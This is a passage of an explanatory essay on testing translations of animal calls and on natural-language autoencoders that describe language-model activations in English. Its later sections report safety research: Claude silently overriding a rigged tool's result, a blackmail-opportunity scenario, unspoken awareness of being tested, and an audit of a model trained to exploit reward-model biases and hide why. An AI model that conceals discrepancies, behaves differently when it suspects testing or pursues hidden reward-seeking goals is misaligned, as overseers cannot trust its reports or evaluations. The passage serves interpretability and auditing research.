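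For an animal, the assumption could easily fail. Suppose whales mostly discuss the texture of echoes, and an accurate translation of one exchange has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the prior. A wrong translator turns the same exchange into small talk about food, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, or 100 times higher. If it keeps producing small talk that is this plausible, the factor grows to 10²⁰ after ten exchanges, so more recordings increase confidence in the wrong translator.

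The two simplified models leave out this danger. In both, the prior gives every plausible text the same probability, whether it is strange or ordinary. A real language model gives common statements far higher probabilities than rare ones. The prompt describing the source's world is meant to correct for this, and telling the model about echolocation would probably help. But people have to write that prompt, so the translations would tend towards whatever people expect whales to discuss.

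A strong prior can also fill in content when the source provides too little evidence. Šnajdr and colleagues gave their small models a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", without any dictionary or examples. One model wrote that Rustam "sees and hears the sound", and another that Rustam and someone called Waruotkin were eating. Both translations are good English and contain the right name, so a reader who recognised it might well trust the rest, but the models could copy the name without understanding anything else. Translations made without any material still averaged 19.7 for overlap with the references, about half the score with full material.

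The translations of agents' messages contain similar invented details. One translation described the picture correctly but added "and a mouse", although there was no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the system had learned how long captions usually are and kept writing until it reached that length.

Even the correct solution to the Welsh puzzle takes some of its meaning from the English sentences. "Bwytaodd" is a past tense, so "bwytaodd siarc eog" means that a shark ate a salmon. But the available English sentences are all general statements, so a report of one event is translated as a claim about the species, "sharks eat salmon". Nothing in the three Welsh sentences could reveal the mistake, but a dictionary would correct it. With a dictionary and examples, the better of the two Kalamang models wrote that Rustam "wants to wash and he feels cold".

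## How would anyone know that an animal translator worked?

Researchers can use a dictionary to catch mistranslations of Kalamang, but nobody has a dictionary of whale codas. Current models predict, imitate or label animal calls, and researchers can test these abilities without knowing what a call means to the animals. An English translation of a call is much harder to test.

### What current models do with animal sounds

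*WhaleLM* predicts the next sperm whale coda in an exchange from the codas before it. The researchers retrained it on altered data to find out which features of the codas matter. Its predictions got worse when they shortened the sequences, reordered the codas or changed a single feature such as rhythm, and codas up to eight places back affected the predictions. According to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Talk to the Animals?*, the codas also predicted the whales' current behavior with 72% accuracy and their next behavior, such as diving, with 86%.

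This is good evidence that codas carry information about behaviour, but a signal can predict a behaviour without referring to it. A yawn predicts that someone will soon go to bed, but it doesn't state that they will. The accuracy figures also depend on how common each behaviour is. If whales dived after 80% of exchanges, a model that always predicted a dive would be right 80% of the time.

In *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe their model as translating, but only in an acoustic sense. They took a model trained on 797,000 music tracks and trained it further on animal sounds, including about 10,000 sperm whale codas. The model divides a recording into short coded pieces, hides some of them and fills the gaps with sounds typical of codas, so it turns a walrus call into something like a coda.

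On an automatic measure of acoustic similarity, converted sounds from four other species and converted beeps that the researchers had placed at random were as close to natural codas as one set of natural codas is to another. A sound can pass for a coda on this measure with no message behind it, just as English can be fluent with no message behind it. Five experts did better than the automatic measure. When they heard a natural coda and a synthetic version of it, they picked out the synthetic one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

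Audio-language models come closest to being interpreters, because they take a recording and a question and answer in English. *NatureLM-audio* (Robinson, Miron and colleagues, 2024) presented the first one designed for animal sounds, which could identify some species missing from its training data. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version. It correctly identified the type of call 88.2% of the time and the animal's life stage 75.3% of the time, while Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that also accepts sound, scored 1.8% and 5.4%. On a test about the number of animals calling, however, the specialised model scored 50.1%, slightly below Qwen3-Omni's 53.1%.

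The correct answers in these tests are labels that people chose. If a biologist saw a hawk and filed the recording under "alarm call", the model is marked correct when it answers "alarm call", whatever the call means to the birds. Plachouras and colleagues also built a training set of 44 million examples from 6.5 million clips, partly by having a language model turn field notes into questions and answers. They had to filter the results because the generated text can contain claims that the recording doesn't support. An audio-language model can therefore learn unsupported claims from its training data as well as make up its own.

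### Patterns without meanings

Luke Rendell, a biologist who has studied sperm whales for almost three decades, doubts that "a really big computer" can work out meanings from patterns. In *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?* (Hulick, 2025), he calls the idea that people could learn to talk with whales "an unfortunate and unjustified promise". He also thinks treating codas as a language could hide what they are. Sperm whales often click over one another and match each other's rhythms, which seems to him more like singing together than conversing. Codas might help a group bond, as music does for people.

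Rendell adds that if any whale or dolphin had a language, researchers would know by now. This argument is weaker, because biologists had studied codas for decades before Sharma and colleagues found that rhythm and tempo combine. His point about meaning is much harder to answer. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* describes differences in the sound of the clicks that resemble those between human vowels, but concludes only that they "might be" meaningful to whales.

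A study led by Yossi Yovel of Tel Aviv University tested whether patterns in sounds reveal their meaning, using sounds whose meaning people partly know. According to ynet's *מחקר ישראלי* (2026), the researchers used recordings of toddlers who could not yet speak fully and were in distress, calling for a particular parent or asking for food. Two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and one on adult speech, grouped the recordings by acoustic features.

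The networks did better than a traditional acoustic method, but they grouped together sounds with different messages and separated sounds with the same message. They also missed the rising urgency in a series of cries, which people hear easily. A network trained on labelled examples might have done better, but nobody can supply such labels for whales. Any inventory based on similarity of sound, including the 32 coda forms that Sinha and Chavan found, may therefore fail to match the meanings too.

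Researchers can sometimes measure success on questions about structure without knowing the correct answers. A *parser* links the elements of a sequence to show which belong together. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, show that a parser choosing at random gets 2/n of the links right on average in a sequence of n elements. With two elements, only one link is possible, so the parser can't be wrong. Chimpanzee sequences are so short that a random parser gets more than 79% of the links right, compared with about 13% for human sentences. Any parser that improves on chance must score even higher.

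That guarantee exists because a short sequence can have only a few structures. For chimpanzee sequences of more than two elements, the random score falls to a little over 56%. Meanings have no similar limit, since even a single call could mean any number of things.

### What went wrong with the signing apes

According to *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), Rendell has also warned that confident claims about decoding animals resemble past overreach that damaged the field's credibility. The attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s are a well-known example. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the history of these attempts as a lesson for research on deceptive AI.

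The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. On first seeing a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers could take this as a new name made from two words, but she might equally have been naming the water and the bird separately. One case can't show which interpretation is right without a record of all the combinations that made no sense, and the researchers mostly noted down the impressive ones.

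Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to sign in sentences, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. The videos showed that Nim's trainers had unknowingly prompted him to make the signs that suited the situation. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had only learned to keep making signs for things they liked until they got a treat. The earlier studies had no control that could rule this out.

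An animal translator could go wrong in the same way. If a language model is given a description of whales feeding, it can write a convincing sentence about food regardless of the codas. The wrong-source control for verbalizers would work here too. The model would receive the same description of the scene but codas from another occasion.

### Putting a conversation back in order

*On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the English output. The translator translates each turn of an exchange without access to the others. A language model reads the translated turns in their real order and in a shuffled order, and chooses the version that makes more sense. If the translator invented its translations, nothing would connect one to the next, so the language model should choose the real order only about half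 the time.

They imagine an exchange in which a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive. The mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the calf objects that it was fifty, and the mother agrees to go after ten more. Each reply depends on the one before, so most other orders would sound odd. An exchange of k turns has k! − 1 wrong orders, which is 23 for these four turns.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs and prefers the real order in 130 of them, or 65%. If the judge were guessing, the result would typically differ from 50% by one *standard error*, √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The result is 15 points above chance, a little over four standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

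This calculation assumes that the 200 comparisons are independent. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai compared each translation with ten shuffled versions and showed every pair twice, because some judges tend to choose whichever version comes first. With that design, 200 comparisons would cover only ten conversations, so a study of whales should use the number of conversations as its sample size. If scores typically varied by 20 points from one conversation to another, the standard error would be 20/√10, or about 6.3 points, and the same 65% would be only 2.4 standard errors above chance.

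The judge also has to be good at the task. Given six paragraphs from English Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 identified the real order 61% of the time and GPT-5 96% of the time, so the researchers used GPT-5 as the judge.

### Tests on human and invented languages

To test whether the shuffle score reflects translation quality, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai used languages with known translations. They took 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little written material online, such as Santali, Tulu and Yakut, and had fifteen language models translate them paragraph by paragraph. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article.

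GPT-3.5 was given a Santali article about a railway line in the Indian city of Patna. When it translated the whole article at once, it produced a coherent but unrelated essay about wild animals and the people who live among them. When it translated one paragraph at a time, it wrote about forest fires, a revolt against the British, a thirsty crow and a man who tricks a tiger. Translating in pieces showed that the model was making things up, because it could no longer keep its story consistent. GPT-5 wrote about the railway in all six paragraphs.

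The researchers also used GPT-5 to create ten languages, along with their speakers and ten texts in each, to imitate the distance between human and animal communication. The speakers of one language communicate by rearranging small organs that orbit their bodies. The table gives the correlation between the shuffle score and the score based on known translations.

| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
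|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translating models | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The high correlations come partly from averaging. Across the 1,500 individual translations of Wikipedia articles, the correlation was 0.54, so the shuffle score accounted for about 29% of the variation in quality (0.54²). Some of the remaining variation is noise, since the English articles are not exact translations of the others. The fifteen models also range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and their abilities differ so much that they would rank similarly on many measures.

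The invented languages are less alien than they sound. GPT-5 wrote both the original texts and the English translations, so the texts probably develop in ways that make sense to a language model. GPT-5 was also the judge. The translators received a description of at least 67,000 characters for each language and its speakers, and nobody could write such a description for sperm whales. The experiments show that the shuffle score can detect good translation, but they don't show that anyone can translate an unknown language well enough to score highly.

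### What the shuffle test misses

A perfect translator can fail the test. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai imagine a herd of cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" Shuffling this exchange changes almost nothing, so even a correct translation would score near 50%. The test also requires separate turns, which whale exchanges may lack if Rendell is right that whales often click at the same time.

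A bad translator can also pass the test. In the researchers' example, every segment of the source starts with a number. A translator that understood only the numbers would get a perfect score, although anyone who read its output would notice the problem.

Other errors would be harder to notice. Suppose a translator turns every statement about diving into one about going to the shops, and every breath into a minute. The calf now asks to go to the shops, its mother replies that they got home only ten minutes ago, and the calf objects that it was fifty. The real order of the turns is as obvious as before, so the score is about the same even though every turn is mistranslated. Like the consistent swap of "cat" and "dog" in the first section, this error preserves the relations between statements and changes only what they are about.

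A translator could even pass the test without using any relations between turns. Sharma and colleagues found that whales gradually stretch their codas during an exchange. If the codas only got longer, a translator could write "I'm a little hungry" for the shortest, "I'm hungry" for a longer one and "I'm starving" for the longest. The judge would put the translations in the right order even though the translator had measured only the length of each coda.

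Researchers could control for this by building a crude translator that uses only features such as length, loudness and background noise. A real translator should clearly beat it. Researchers could also relabel the real translator's vocabulary in several consistent ways and rerun the test. If the relabelled versions score as well as the original, the test gives no reason to prefer the original words.

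These problems would get worse if the shuffle score were used to reward translators during training, as Paradise, Gruber and Kalai suggest it could be. Training would then favour whatever made the order easy to guess. The test is still useful as a first filter, because it rejects a translator that makes up each turn separately and can be run without disturbing the whales.

### When watching is enough

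Paradise, Gruber and Kalai also argue mathematically that observation can be better value than experiments while translators are still poor. Suppose researchers have N candidate translators and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how implausible each translation is, given whatever else they observed. They choose the translator with the lowest average loss on m recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is at most

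(lowest loss of any candidate) + √(2 ln(N/δ)/m)

With a million candidate translators, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.06. An experiment might teach researchers more than a recording, but recordings are much cheaper. If each experiment gives at most one bit of information about the right translator and costs 2,400 times as much as a recording, a quarter of the experimental budget buys enough recordings to come within about 0.05 of the loss that the experiments would reach.

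The result is only as good as the loss. If the loss comes from the shuffle test, the formula finds a translator whose output has an obvious order, and the translator that writes about shops does as well as the correct one. Observations such as depth or feeding would help to tell these two translators apart, because whales that talk about diving should sometimes dive. But two meanings may fit every recorded situation equally well. The researchers list fine distinctions as an exception, where interaction may be particularly useful.

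### Asking questions that separate two meanings

In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) studied this problem with an invented language whose meanings they knew. They call it the *kangaroo effect* when a word silently becomes attached to the wrong meaning. The name comes from an apocryphal story in which Captain Cook's expedition asked local people for an animal's name and wrote down the answer, but couldn't check what question the local people thought they were answering.

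Their world has 32 scenes. Each contains one to four triangles or circles, which are red or blue and moving fast or still. In the "alien" language, the word *zumu* means "red and fast", and three other words cover the remaining combinations of colour and motion. Two more mark odd and even numbers. There are no words for shapes. An informant looks at a scene and says the words that apply. The learner, an ordinary computer program, has to work out what each word means.

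The learner starts with 32 possible meanings for each word and removes those that conflict with what it hears. If the informant says "zumu" for a fast red triangle, "red and fast" and "red triangle" both remain possible. The two meanings agree on 24 of the 32 scenes, so three scenes chosen at random have about a 42% chance (0.75³) of all failing to separate them. A single fast red circle would separate them, because the informant would say "zumu" for it if the word means "red and fast" but not if it means "red triangle".

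Before accepting a meaning, the learner has to correctly predict in each of several new scenes whether the informant will use the word. Cordella and Cappelli compared scenes chosen at random with scenes chosen to divide the remaining meanings as evenly as possible. They also tried each version with and without a second round of tests for unresolved words. They ran each of the four conditions in 50 randomly generated worlds. The table shows the average result for the six words.

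| Choice of test scenes | Second round | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 4.18 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Random | Yes | 4.36 | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| Chosen to separate meanings | No | 4.06 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Chosen to separate meanings | Yes | 4.72 | 0.00 | 1.28 |

With random scenes and no second round, the learner accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of the 50 worlds, compared with none of the worlds when the scenes were chosen. Choosing scenes initially left more words unresolved, because a failed prediction blocks acceptance even when the failure corrects the learner's mistake. The second round then recovered 33 words, all correctly, compared with ten for random scenes, one of them wrong. The learner accepted "red triangle" for *zumu* because the only test scene in which it heard the word was a fast red triangle.

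These runs used a simulated informant that always followed the rules. When GPT-4o-mini took its place in ten worlds, the results were identical.

More data would not have removed the need for better questions. In another experiment, the researchers showed a learner only the 24 scenes on which "red and fast" and "red triangle" agree. A statistical learner that could not choose its own scenes settled on the wrong meaning in all 50 runs. The full method, when it could construct other scenes, never accepted the wrong meaning and found the right one in 28 runs. When the other scenes did not exist, it reported both meanings as possible in 9 runs and left the word unresolved in 41. A translator of whale codas that could report two possible meanings would be more useful than one that always chose between them.

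The method also suggests a safer role for a language model, which is to propose meanings for a program to test. Cordella and Cappelli added two words whose meanings were not on the learner's list. One applied only if a scene had more objects than the scene before it. Without help, the learner left both unresolved. They then asked a language model to propose meanings, and the program tested each one against past observations and new predictions, so a meaning could not be accepted just because it sounded plausible. The program solved 18% of these cases with proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72% with proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it accepted no wrong meanings.

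An animal would be a much less helpful informant than the simulated one, which answered every question and used a vocabulary that followed a few fixed rules in a tiny world. When the researchers made the simulated informant wrongly add or omit each word 2% of the time, the learner still accepted no wrong meanings, but the number of correct ones fell from 4.72 to 3.54 per world. At 10%, it found only 1.16 correct meanings per world and accepted five wrong ones across the 50 worlds. Real calls probably vary far more, since hunger, age and distance can all affect them.

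### Playing calls back to animals

Biologists can play an animal a recorded call of their choice and observe what it does, which is somewhat like asking it a question. This method, called *playback*, reverses the kangaroo experiment, in which the learner presented a scene and waited for a word. It also resembles changing a network's activations to see what the network does next, which the next section covers.

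Mickey Pardo, a behavioural ecologist, trained a model to predict which elephant a call was addressed to, and concluded that elephants use something like names. The model's success shows that the calls differ by recipient, but not that elephants hear them as names. As Communications of the ACM explains, researchers can check this by playing a call to the elephant it supposedly names and seeing whether it responds as expected.

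An elephant that approaches the loudspeaker might be responding to its name, or only to a relative's voice. To distinguish between these, researchers can play it two calls from the same caller, recorded in similar situations, one addressed to it and one to another elephant. It should respond more strongly to its own call if the call contains its name, and equally to both if it recognises only the caller. The people who score the responses should not know which call they are hearing, or they could repeat the mistakes of the ape researchers.

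Even if an animal clearly responds more strongly to one call, that call could contain its name, mean "come here, you" or carry a tone that the caller uses only with close companions. Each possibility needs its own comparison. For instance, a name should also work when a different caller uses it, but a private tone might not. The dogs that look at the door when they hear "outside" raise the same problem, because their response fits several meanings.

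Playback can also harm animals or change the behaviour that researchers want to study. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai cite experiments in which male sperm whales broke off feeding or resting dives and gathered after hearing recordings of killer whales. Song sparrows that heard recordings of predators throughout a breeding season produced 40% fewer young. Groups of marmosets became friendlier for a time when they heard recordings of friendly calls every day, and the researchers might have mistaken this for natural behaviour.

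Synthetic calls would let researchers change one feature at a time, such as a single gap between clicks. But Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that *WhAM*'s output may not yet be good enough for playback. One of their experts thought the timing of the synthetic clicks was closer to echolocation than to codas. If a whale ignored an altered synthetic coda, the altered feature might not matter, or the whale might not recognise the sound as a coda. Researchers would first have to show that whales respond to an unaltered synthetic coda as they do to the original recording.

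## Does changing the source's states bear the translation out?

Biologists test an interpretation of an animal's call by playing the call back and watching what the animal does. Researchers who study a neural network can go further by changing its internal state directly. If the translation correctly describes a state that affects the model's behaviour, changing that state should change the behaviour in the way the translation implies.

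Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which seemed to answer the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas. The researchers who ran it suppressed the model's representation of Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the representation had played no part in the answer, the model would still have answered "Austin", so the experiment could have refuted the description in a way that a reconstruction score can't.

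### Editing the English to change the model

An NLA makes such experiments much easier to set up, since its reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor R then read the original description z and the edited description z′, and the difference between its outputs gave a direction:

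Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They scaled this direction to α times the length of the activation h and added it to h, as in the steering formula in the first section.

Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.5, 0.9) for the rabbit description and (0.8, 0.5) for the mouse description. Subtracting the first from the second gives Δ = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If the original activation h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with α = 0.5 the added vector is (1.5, −2), which has length 2.5. The new activation is then (4.5, 2). The subtraction should largely cancel whatever the two descriptions share, including the invented white jacket.

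The researchers changed the activation only at the line break and let Claude write the second line. With α at 0.5 or above, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also replaced the entire activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The failure on Opus doesn't refute the description, because the plan may be mainly at another layer or spread over several tokens. But a failed edit can usually be explained away like this, which makes the test less demanding.

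The successes have a simpler explanation too. The edited description contained the word "mouse" many times, so the added vector may just have made that word more likely, whether or not Claude had planned a rhyme.

### From reward to penalty

In a second experiment, the edited words did not name the answer. A user asked Claude for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt, which Claude received before the user's message, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did.

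Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, changing "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting directions over five descriptions and added the average to the activation at that token only. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and it still always answered with a number. Adding a random vector had less effect.

The random vector shows that not every disturbance at that token would have broken Claude's habit of giving even numbers, but it doesn't show that the edit worked because of its meaning. A random direction among thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses, while the difference between two English descriptions probably does. Odd numbers were also Claude's default, so an edit that merely weakened the information about the reward could have had the same effect as one that turned the reward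 into a penalty. A harder test would edit the description to reward multiples of ten, because nothing else would lead Claude to favour them.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to Claude's choice, but not that it is a belief. They point out that the steering would work equally well on a representation of the instructions, or on a disposition towards a particular output. The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

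### Edits with opposite meanings

A better control is to compare edits with different meanings. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers and often interrupts its reasoning with a paragraph that starts with "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA on the model, took activations at paragraph breaks, and edited the descriptions to predict either that the model would express doubt or that the solution would continue. The table gives the share of continuations in which the next paragraph opened with doubt.

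| Vector added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

At a low strength (α = 0.25), each edit had a clear effect only where its meaning implied a change, so the effect can't come merely from adding a vector built from English. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt.

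The continuing edit was also useful over whole solutions. Vitenko averaged it over 35 points in one solution and added that direction repeatedly while the model worked on school mathematics problems. The model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. But a direction built from the doubt edit did not add doubt when used this way.

These experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer, because a researcher writes the new words and the reconstructor finds a direction for them. Vitenko's edits worked even though the NLA reached an FVE of only 0.30 on activations from written reasoning and one of its descriptions quoted a sentence the model never wrote. Vitenko acknowledges not testing hand-written descriptions in place of the verbalizer's. If the hand-written ones steered the model equally well, a successful edit would be little evidence that the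 original description was true.

The same doubt applies to the rabbit example. If the verbalizer had wrongly written "horse", changing "horse" to "mouse" might still have put a mouse in the poem. Researchers could check this by putting a false word in the description and then editing that word. If this works as well as editing the original word did, the steering doesn't confirm that the original word was correct.

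### A rigged calculator and replies in Russian

Evidence from outside the NLA avoids this problem. In one safety test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to that answer.

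Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each of a network's learned directions contributed to a particular output. A direction for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the original problem. Claude drew on the tool's result when it replied, but more strongly on this earlier answer. The graph is an estimate, not an intervention, but it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's words, so its agreement with the account is good evidence that Claude had calculated the answer in advance.

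The graph gives less support to the descriptions' references to deception, which first appeared at the token where Claude gave its answer. From this timing, the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but it rests on the descriptions alone.

After Claude replied in Russian to an English message, the researchers examined five such switches, to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before it began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. When the researchers changed the vodka in the Russian case to champagne, Claude still replied in Russian.

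Claude seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples are strong corroboration because they existed independently of the NLA. The researchers would have to retrain the model without the examples to show that they caused the behaviour, and they do not report doing so.

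People might, however, have thought of these explanations without the NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the causes and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts for both the calculator and the foreign languages. Opus 4.5 did so in ten attempts for the calculator and six for the languages. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. Even so, an NLA may often be more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for producing them.

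### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives Claude a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined and said nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

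Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each response, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and had a language model look for references to a test. They counted the response as aware if at least one description contained such a reference.

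Anthropic first compared tests with real use. Awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reported awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The percentages look large because a response counts if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If the descriptions were independent, only about 0.6% of them would need to refer to a test for 26% of responses to count. The same calculation turns the 1% for ordinary conversations into 0.02%, so the difference between tests and real use is still at least thirtyfold.

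The second manipulation was steering. The researchers built vectors by taking activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting activations for a matched prompt. Adding the vectors raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it. The third manipulation was to have Claude rewrite the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

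The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than Claude openly expressed, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's stated suspicion did not mention it. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions and do not treat a score of 20% as a 20% belief.

Results on a smaller model were weaker. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found signs of awareness in fewer than 5% of cases on three benchmarks. Asking the model directly produced more such signs, but the question offered "evaluation" as a possible answer. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, a question like this can lead a model to draw a conclusion it had not drawn before.

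### A test or an artificial-looking prompt?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested. Test prompts also tend to look artificial, and a state that tracked only their artificial look or their benchmark format would respond to all three manipulations as such a belief would.

This is clearly right about the comparison with real use and about the rewritten prompts, which changed a prompt's appearance along with the evidence that it was a test. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness are ambiguous for the same reason. One referred to a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known science benchmark. A model can recognise a style of question without concluding that someone is testing it.

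The steering vectors came from an explicit statement about testing, which seems to make steering a better answer to the objection. But the researchers added them at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so a rise in measured awareness may only show that the verbalizer can describe what they added. Subtracting the vectors is more informative, though it could also remove a representation of artificiality. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds that the result of this kind of subtraction depends heavily on which prompts researchers choose.

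Work on probes shows that this confusion occurs in practice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that probes for test awareness can respond to a prompt's format instead of its context. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a finding that training on pairs in which format and context vary independently recovers a real signal about context, so a model may represent both.

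The same design could settle what the NLA is describing. The table shows what each account predicts for references to a test.

| Prompt | State tracks being tested | State tracks artificial look |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question, signs of a test | Many | Many |
| Exam-style question, from a student doing homework | Few | Many |
| Casual message, signs of a test | Many | Few |
| Casual message, from an ordinary user | Few | Few |

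The two middle rows distinguish the accounts. The signs of a test should be indirect, because a verbalizer could otherwise repeat the word "test" from the prompt. For example, the user might mention earlier in the conversation that they work on an AI company's safety team. The prompts in each pair should otherwise match closely, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic.

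Šekrst and Geld also suggest using the NLA's editing method. Researchers would change only the clause about a test and see whether the reconstruction changes. They would mark the clause as unverified if it doesn't, and could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions if it does. For example, if Claude has a chance to delete someone's files and a belief about testing affects its behaviour, changing "a safety test" to "a real user's files" should make it more careful, while changing "artificial" to "natural" should have less effect.

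### The auditing game

An auditor would also want to know whether the descriptions help find something another team has hidden. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it believed would score highly with a *reward model*, a model that grades answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

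The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it showed that the model had learned its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Anthropic reports that it succeeded less than 3% of the time without one, even with other tools for reading activations.

This is a real advantage, but most audits still failed. If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the others. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect a habit it had already seen with the idea of reward-model bias, and did little to help it find more of the odd habits. When the auditor could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, it often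 found them almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. When it could search all the training data, it mostly searched the data from later training, and the NLA raised its success rate.

The researchers trained this NLA only on general text, but it started as a copy of the model under audit, so the verbalizer's weights also held information about the fictional study. The verbalizer could have described the study from that information instead of from the activations. However, an NLA for a later layer often produced text about particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the verbalizer's output depended on the activations. A firmer check would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had written the same recipe. Whether the description came from the weights or the activations may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden goal,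 because the information in the weights also came from the model under audit, but it does matter for the claim that the goal was active when the model wrote the recipe.

### Predicting what a model would have done

A description that explains a behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will change. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

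The study used 1,294 claims of the form "this edit to the prompt would change this behaviour", each found true or false by experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim, either from the transcript alone or with a tool for reading Gemma's activations. The score is the probability that it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Evidence | Score |
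|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 did no better with them either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

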